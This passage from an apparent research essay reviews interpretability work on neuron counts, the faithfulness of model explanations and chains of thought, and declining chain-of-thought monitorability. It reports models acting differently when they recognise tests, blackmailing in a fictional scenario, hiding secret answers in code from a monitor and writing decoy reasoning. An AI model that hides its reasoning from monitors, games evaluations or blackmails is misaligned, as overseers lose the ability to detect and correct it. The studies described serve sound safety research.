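| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
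| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%), but the number needed rises because they have so many more. inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. That model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The headline figure of 7.8% covers only the neurons in the chosen experts.

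The LessWrong author guessed that a single pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, but noted in a footnote that the numbers were made up. Gemma's count falls inside that range. A person who spent ten seconds on each neuron would need about 800 hours to read the 286,000 descriptions for one token.

Much smaller counts are also correct for narrower questions. Two hundred or fewer connections were enough for most rating judgments, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough for arithmetic. Those studies measured what distinguishes one answer from another on prompts of the same form. The larger count includes everything that keeps the text grammatical, in the right language and on the right topic. A short list of components may therefore explain why an essay got a 4 instead of a 2, even though the model needs far more of them to grade essays at all. inneratom-ai credits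 earlier work at the research lab Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, which supports this reading.

The claim that components act independently has the least support. Researchers can test it by removing two components, first separately and then together. Suppose that removing either one alone lowers the right answer's score by 1. If they act independently, removing both should lower it by 2. If one only passes on what the other supplies, removing both lowers it by only 1. A third possibility is that each can cover for the other, in which case removing one may not lower the score at all, while removing both lowers it a great deal. Facts that a model loses only after many neurons are changed look like this last case.

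Checking every pair soon becomes impractical. A circuit of 200 components has 19,900 pairs, and 286,000 neurons have about 41 billion, not counting groups of three. Interactions occur even in Othello-GPT, where one neuron suppresses another although the rules are as local as any yet found. The commenters' limits therefore matter more to the heuristics thesis than the share of neurons with a readable label. People or models can work through the connections if each neuron interacts with five others, but if it interacts with thousands, labels will leave most of the process unexplained.

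### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They thought that even nearly complete reverse-engineering was still "far out of reach", that the field's useful results had come from highly incomplete understanding, and that rapid progress in AI had created more urgent problems.

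Another reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct a state, but in hindsight they could not say how much a smaller error helped. They learned more from concrete tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on a few learned features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

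Their example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This is a small process account that identifies recognising the test as one of the steps behind the good behaviour, without requiring an inventory of the model's parts.

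Nanda and colleagues don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. One reply to their post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had the theory. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the older goal, because researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The argument for ambitious work is most persuasive for problems nobody has anticipated, since a concrete task can only measure progress on a problem someone has already noticed.

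Anthropic's team followed a year later, moving from a long-term programme of breaking networks into interpretable components to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions, and often has to find out what the model was responding to when it acted.

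These arguments are about urgency and don't imply that a network's parts are unreadable. Shone and Dunlap published their results on neurons through Anthropic's own fellowship programme only ten days before the announcement.

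## What models say about how they reached a judgment

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it seems to combine a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. Anthropic's researchers asked it how it got 95, and it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But the researchers found no carrying in the computation they traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had to find its own way of adding in a single pass, so training didn't force its explanation to match its method.

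Suppose someone asks Claude to show its working before it answers, and it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1". Later forward passes can use the 15 and the 1, so this written step may be part of how Claude reaches its answer, even though the same words were false as a report of how it did the sum without written working.

### What faithfulness requires

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to a scratchpad. A chain of thought is faithful if the answer depends on it and it leaves out nothing that made much difference to the answer. It can meet only the first condition if, for example, a user hints at a favourite answer and the model writes a slanted argument for that answer without mentioning the hint. The model may then follow the argument to its answer, but a reader would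 not learn why the argument was slanted.

An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, so it is faithful only if it correctly describes what happened. Even a correct description may be a coincidence. Claude's account would have been true if it had carried the 1, but it would probably have given the same account either way. Such explanations are reliable only if they change when the process changes.

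### A planted cause

People also leave out causes of their own choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all said no when asked whether it had affected their choice.

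Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran a similar test on four small language models. It used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Each question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The models also answered every question without this sentence, and the effect of the cue is

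rise = share choosing X with the cue − share choosing X without it

The subtraction matters because three of the models chose X about 22% of the time anyway. To get an explanation, Eftekharizadeh added "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and let the model continue for up to 48 tokens.

| Model | Rise in choosing X | Explanations mentioning the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
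| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.8% or less |

Eftekharizadeh read every apparent mention by hand and searched the other explanations for missed ones. Among 8,464 explanations, the search found only eight more, and in seven of them the length limit had cut the text off just before the word for the expert. The count is therefore reliable for what the models wrote, though they might have mentioned the expert more often in longer explanations. Qwen3-8B's figure is higher partly because it mentioned the cue more often when it disagreed with it. It mentioned the cue in 16.7% of cases where it had resisted the cue, but in only 3.1% of cases where it had followed it.

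The wording of the question may partly explain the omission. "Why did you choose X?" often invites arguments for X, and a person who had simply trusted an expert might also reply with arguments. The explanation would still be no better a guide to what caused the answer. The models were also small, and the Qwen models had their usual step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger models may do better.

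### What would count as internal evidence

If an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the computation that writes it may never use the cue, or may use it without naming it. To check whether the computation uses the cue, Eftekharizadeh intervened on the models' internal states and measured how much their probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed.

Results of this kind can look favourable for reasons unrelated to the cue. Copying any unfamiliar state into a network may disturb its output, for instance, whatever that state represents. The proposed standard is to pair each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable under test. Only the excess counts:

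specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

| Favourable result | Innocent explanation | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for any text | Random components of the same kind and layer | The top components had 1.85 times the random effect, below the required 2 |
| States copied from the answering run change the output | Any copied states would | States from a run with a different cue | The changes were almost equal (0.194 and 0.189) |
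| Removing a direction that encodes the cue changes the output | Removing any direction fitted this way would | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels | The control had 61–76% of the largest effect |

In the last row, for Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction predicted very accurately which option the expert had named (*R*² = 0.95). Removing that direction moved the output about 0.28% as far as changing the cue itself would have. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than that of a random direction matched to the typical variation in the model's states. But a direction that the same procedure fitted to scrambled labels had most of the same effect. Without that comparison, a researcher could have reported that the explanation uses the cue.

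Eftekharizadeh required the control's share to stay below half, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. None of the three main models met the full standard. Llama-3.2-1B, which was added later, met it on one test, which replaced the direction's value with the value from a different cue. The size of the edits alone might explain this result, because the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along one control direction and twelve times as large as those along the other.

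To prevent researchers from searching for a good result, the standard also requires them to choose the layer before they know whether the intervention works there, fix every threshold in advance, and analyse the final test data once. Llama-3.2-1B illustrates the need for these rules, because removing its cue direction seemed to have a real effect on the data used for design choices (+0.0018), but the effect on the test data was −0.0006 and not distinguishable from zero.

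Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the study did not establish causal use of the cue. That caution is right, because the study's main test was narrow. It edited the model's state at the end of the question but left the expert's sentence in the prompt, so the model could still attend to it directly while writing the explanation. The comparison also changed two things at once, because a cue that named a different option no longer agreed with the answer the model was explaining. The results are better evidence about the methods than about the models, since each method produced a figure that would have looked convincing without its control.

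### Changing the reasoning before the answer

Chains of thought are easier to test because an experimenter can change the text. For example, a model comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m might write "110 cm = 1.10 m" and "1.20 is larger than 1.10", then answer 1.2 m.

One test is to cut the text short and ask for an answer. If the model gives the same answer whether the text includes both sentences, one or neither, the answer did not depend on them. Another test is to edit the text, for example by replacing 1.10 with 1.30. If the answer changes to 110 cm, the answer depends on the written number. If it stays the same, the model may not be using the text, or it may have detected the mistake.

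Resampling measures how a sentence affects the answer without planting mistakes. The experimenter deletes the sentence and lets the model continue from that point many times, then does the same with the sentence in place. If 90 of 100 continuations end in "1.2 m" with the sentence and 60 of 100 without it, the sentence raised the chance of that answer by 30 percentage points. Every continuation is text the model would actually write.

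In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues truncated and edited models' reasoning on several kinds of question and found that answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Later studies used resampling to find out which sentences matter. In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues studied reasoning models on hard maths problems and found that the most influential sentences tended to set out a plan or abandon an approach, while sentences that carried out a calculation usually had less influence. One plausible reason is that a model can easily redo a missing calculation, but a different plan changes the steps that follow.

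A model may also rewrite a deleted sentence a few lines later, which would hide the sentence's importance. Uzay Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. They also studied models that resorted to blackmail in a fictional company, where sentences about self-protection sometimes appeared but had little effect on whether the models blackmailed anyone. A motive can therefore appear in a chain of thought before an action without causing it. Handwritten edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling, so earlier studies that relied on edits may have underestimated how much models use their reasoning.

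How much an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with difficulty. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, argued that transformers' architecture forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this for the hardest problems. During a programming job, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that it needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and to hide the answers in the code. Astra could solve them, but a monitoring model with access to all its text and actions always detected the mathematical work.

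An easier question gave the opposite result. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a fact takes little serial work, and the text about the mug can hardly have supplied the name.

### Reasoning that affects the answer but omits its cause

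The reasoning may still be incomplete. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test in which researchers put hints about the answer in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. These rates are well above those for explanations in the planted-cue study, but the models and hints were different, so the gap does not show that reasoning before an answer is generally more likely to reveal what influenced the answer.

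Macar and colleagues found that a hint the model didn't mention made small changes to many sentences in its reasoning. The hint's influence persisted even after they deleted it from the prompt, because the reasoning itself carried that influence. Resampling would correctly show that the answer depended on the reasoning, but the hint that caused the answer wouldn't be mentioned anywhere in it.

OpenAI checks for such omissions with a method from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. A tester changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and a second model tries to tell from the reasoning alone whether the change affected the answer. When health questions included a patient's opinion, GPT-6 Astra's answers shifted in response, but the model often gave what looked like an independent rationale in its reasoning. Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers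 more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. For this model and task, the final answer sometimes revealed more about what had influenced it than the reasoning did.

### Training a model to describe its own choices

Models can accurately describe themselves under some conditions. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things such as a flat, a loan or a holiday according to random weights. For example, a model might learn to weigh natural light three times as heavily as quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

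When the researchers then asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers tracked the weights they had learned. Further training on correct reports made these answers more accurate. Accuracy also improved for choices where the researchers had not trained the models to follow particular weights, which is harder to explain by memorisation.

This is strong evidence that a model can report something true about its own judgments without reading it in the prompt. But a correct list of weights is an input-output explanation, and as Hoffman pointed out about judges, many procedures produce the same weights. A model could also produce the right list by imagining a few choices and noticing which option it prefers, much as an outside observer would. To test whether models can report more than that, researchers could train two models to make identical choices through different internal processes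 and see whether their reports differ.

Other studies suggest that models have some access to their own states. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than another, equally capable model can predict it. In October 2025, Anthropic planted concepts in Claude's internal states and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the planted concept in about a fifth of trials, so the ability exists but is unreliable.

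Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for this mixture. They identified a limited set of internal representations that a model can report, control and use in flexible reasoning. Much more of the model's processing is automatic and lies outside this set. If addition is automatic, it is unsurprising that Claude describes it wrongly, and Claude's report of a conclusion it is holding in mind would deserve more trust. The idea that addition is automatic is a conjecture, which researchers could test by looking for the rough estimate and the last digit among the reportable representations.

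### Preferences that resist description

Even with perfect access to its own process, a model could not fully explain a judgment that words can't fully capture. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including accepted papers, merged code and popular stories, and turned the judgments into 42 prediction tasks.

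For each task they compared three kinds of model. The first could use only properties that a program can check, such as how many software tests a change repairs. The second could also use criteria written in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third learned from the texts and the judgments directly. The articulability gap is the amount by which the third beats the second:

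articulability gap = score of the directly trained model − score with programs and written criteria

In coding, maths, journalism and law, at least 85% of the preference could be put into words. The share that couldn't be was largest in peer review and creative writing, and it tended to grow with the number of people who took part in a judgment. Some of this share might reflect criteria that researchers failed to think of, so Spangher and colleagues used several automatic methods to propose criteria and estimated how much the undiscovered ones could add. They don't claim to have proved that what remains is tacit knowledge.

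The study is about human preferences and did not ask any model to explain itself, but it suggests a limit on explanations from AI graders. If a grader has learned what makes reviewers like a paper, a list of its criteria could be accurate and still omit a noticeable part of what determines its scores. Asking the grader to stick to the list would not solve this, because models that put more weight on written criteria lost more of the preference that those criteria missed.

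### Reasoning that newer models leave unwritten

One reason to read chains of thought is that models need them to solve hard problems, but in 2026 that need shrank. The UK AI Security Institute measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty measured by how long people would take. GPT-6 Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

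A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, supports the same conclusion. It used a broader set of 37 benchmarks and put the time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra came close to the top score on many of the tests. Before Astra, the same team's median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Lindsey gave similar progress in Claude Mythos 5.2 as one reason his team changed its aims.

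OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of reasoning and more often writes almost nothing. On three tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. On two others, including the one with patients' opinions, Astra's reasoning was still less informative even when it was long.

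Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI told models how to write their chains of thought, for example by avoiding certain words. When the chains ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Korbak's other reason for trusting written reasoning was that models struggle to suppress information even when told to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already described chain-of-thought monitoring as a fragile opportunity.

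Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes for the decline. First, better initial training makes models smarter even without written reasoning. Second, models have become better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. Third, OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the content of chains of thought so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there, but reasoning now mixes with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages.

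Written reasoning can still be evidence about process despite these findings. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it does write it. Asked whether 1.2 m or 110 cm is longer, it might correctly choose 1.2 m with no written reasoning, yet switch to 110 cm after an experimenter changes "1.10 m" to "1.30 m" in its reasoning. Turning reasoning off tests whether the model needs the text, while editing or resampling the text tests whether the model uses it. A process explanation based on a chain of thought needs the second test, and a good result on one kind of problem may not hold for easier problems or for the next model.

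Models may need written reasoning least for everyday judgments. A person can compare two lengths in seconds and rate a summary in a few minutes, far less than the half-hour that Astra manages on maths. That figure may not apply to everyday judgments, but a model that can make them in a single pass could settle on a verdict before writing its reasons, even though the reasons appear first.

Researchers can also get text directly from a model's internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to rebuild the state from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must carry more information about the state. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used these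 descriptions to find cases in which the model's internal states represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

The two copies are trained to reconstruct the state accurately, not to describe it truthfully. They could in principle both use a misleading phrase that still identifies the right state, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A description, like a probe's reading, also doesn't show that the state affected the judgment.
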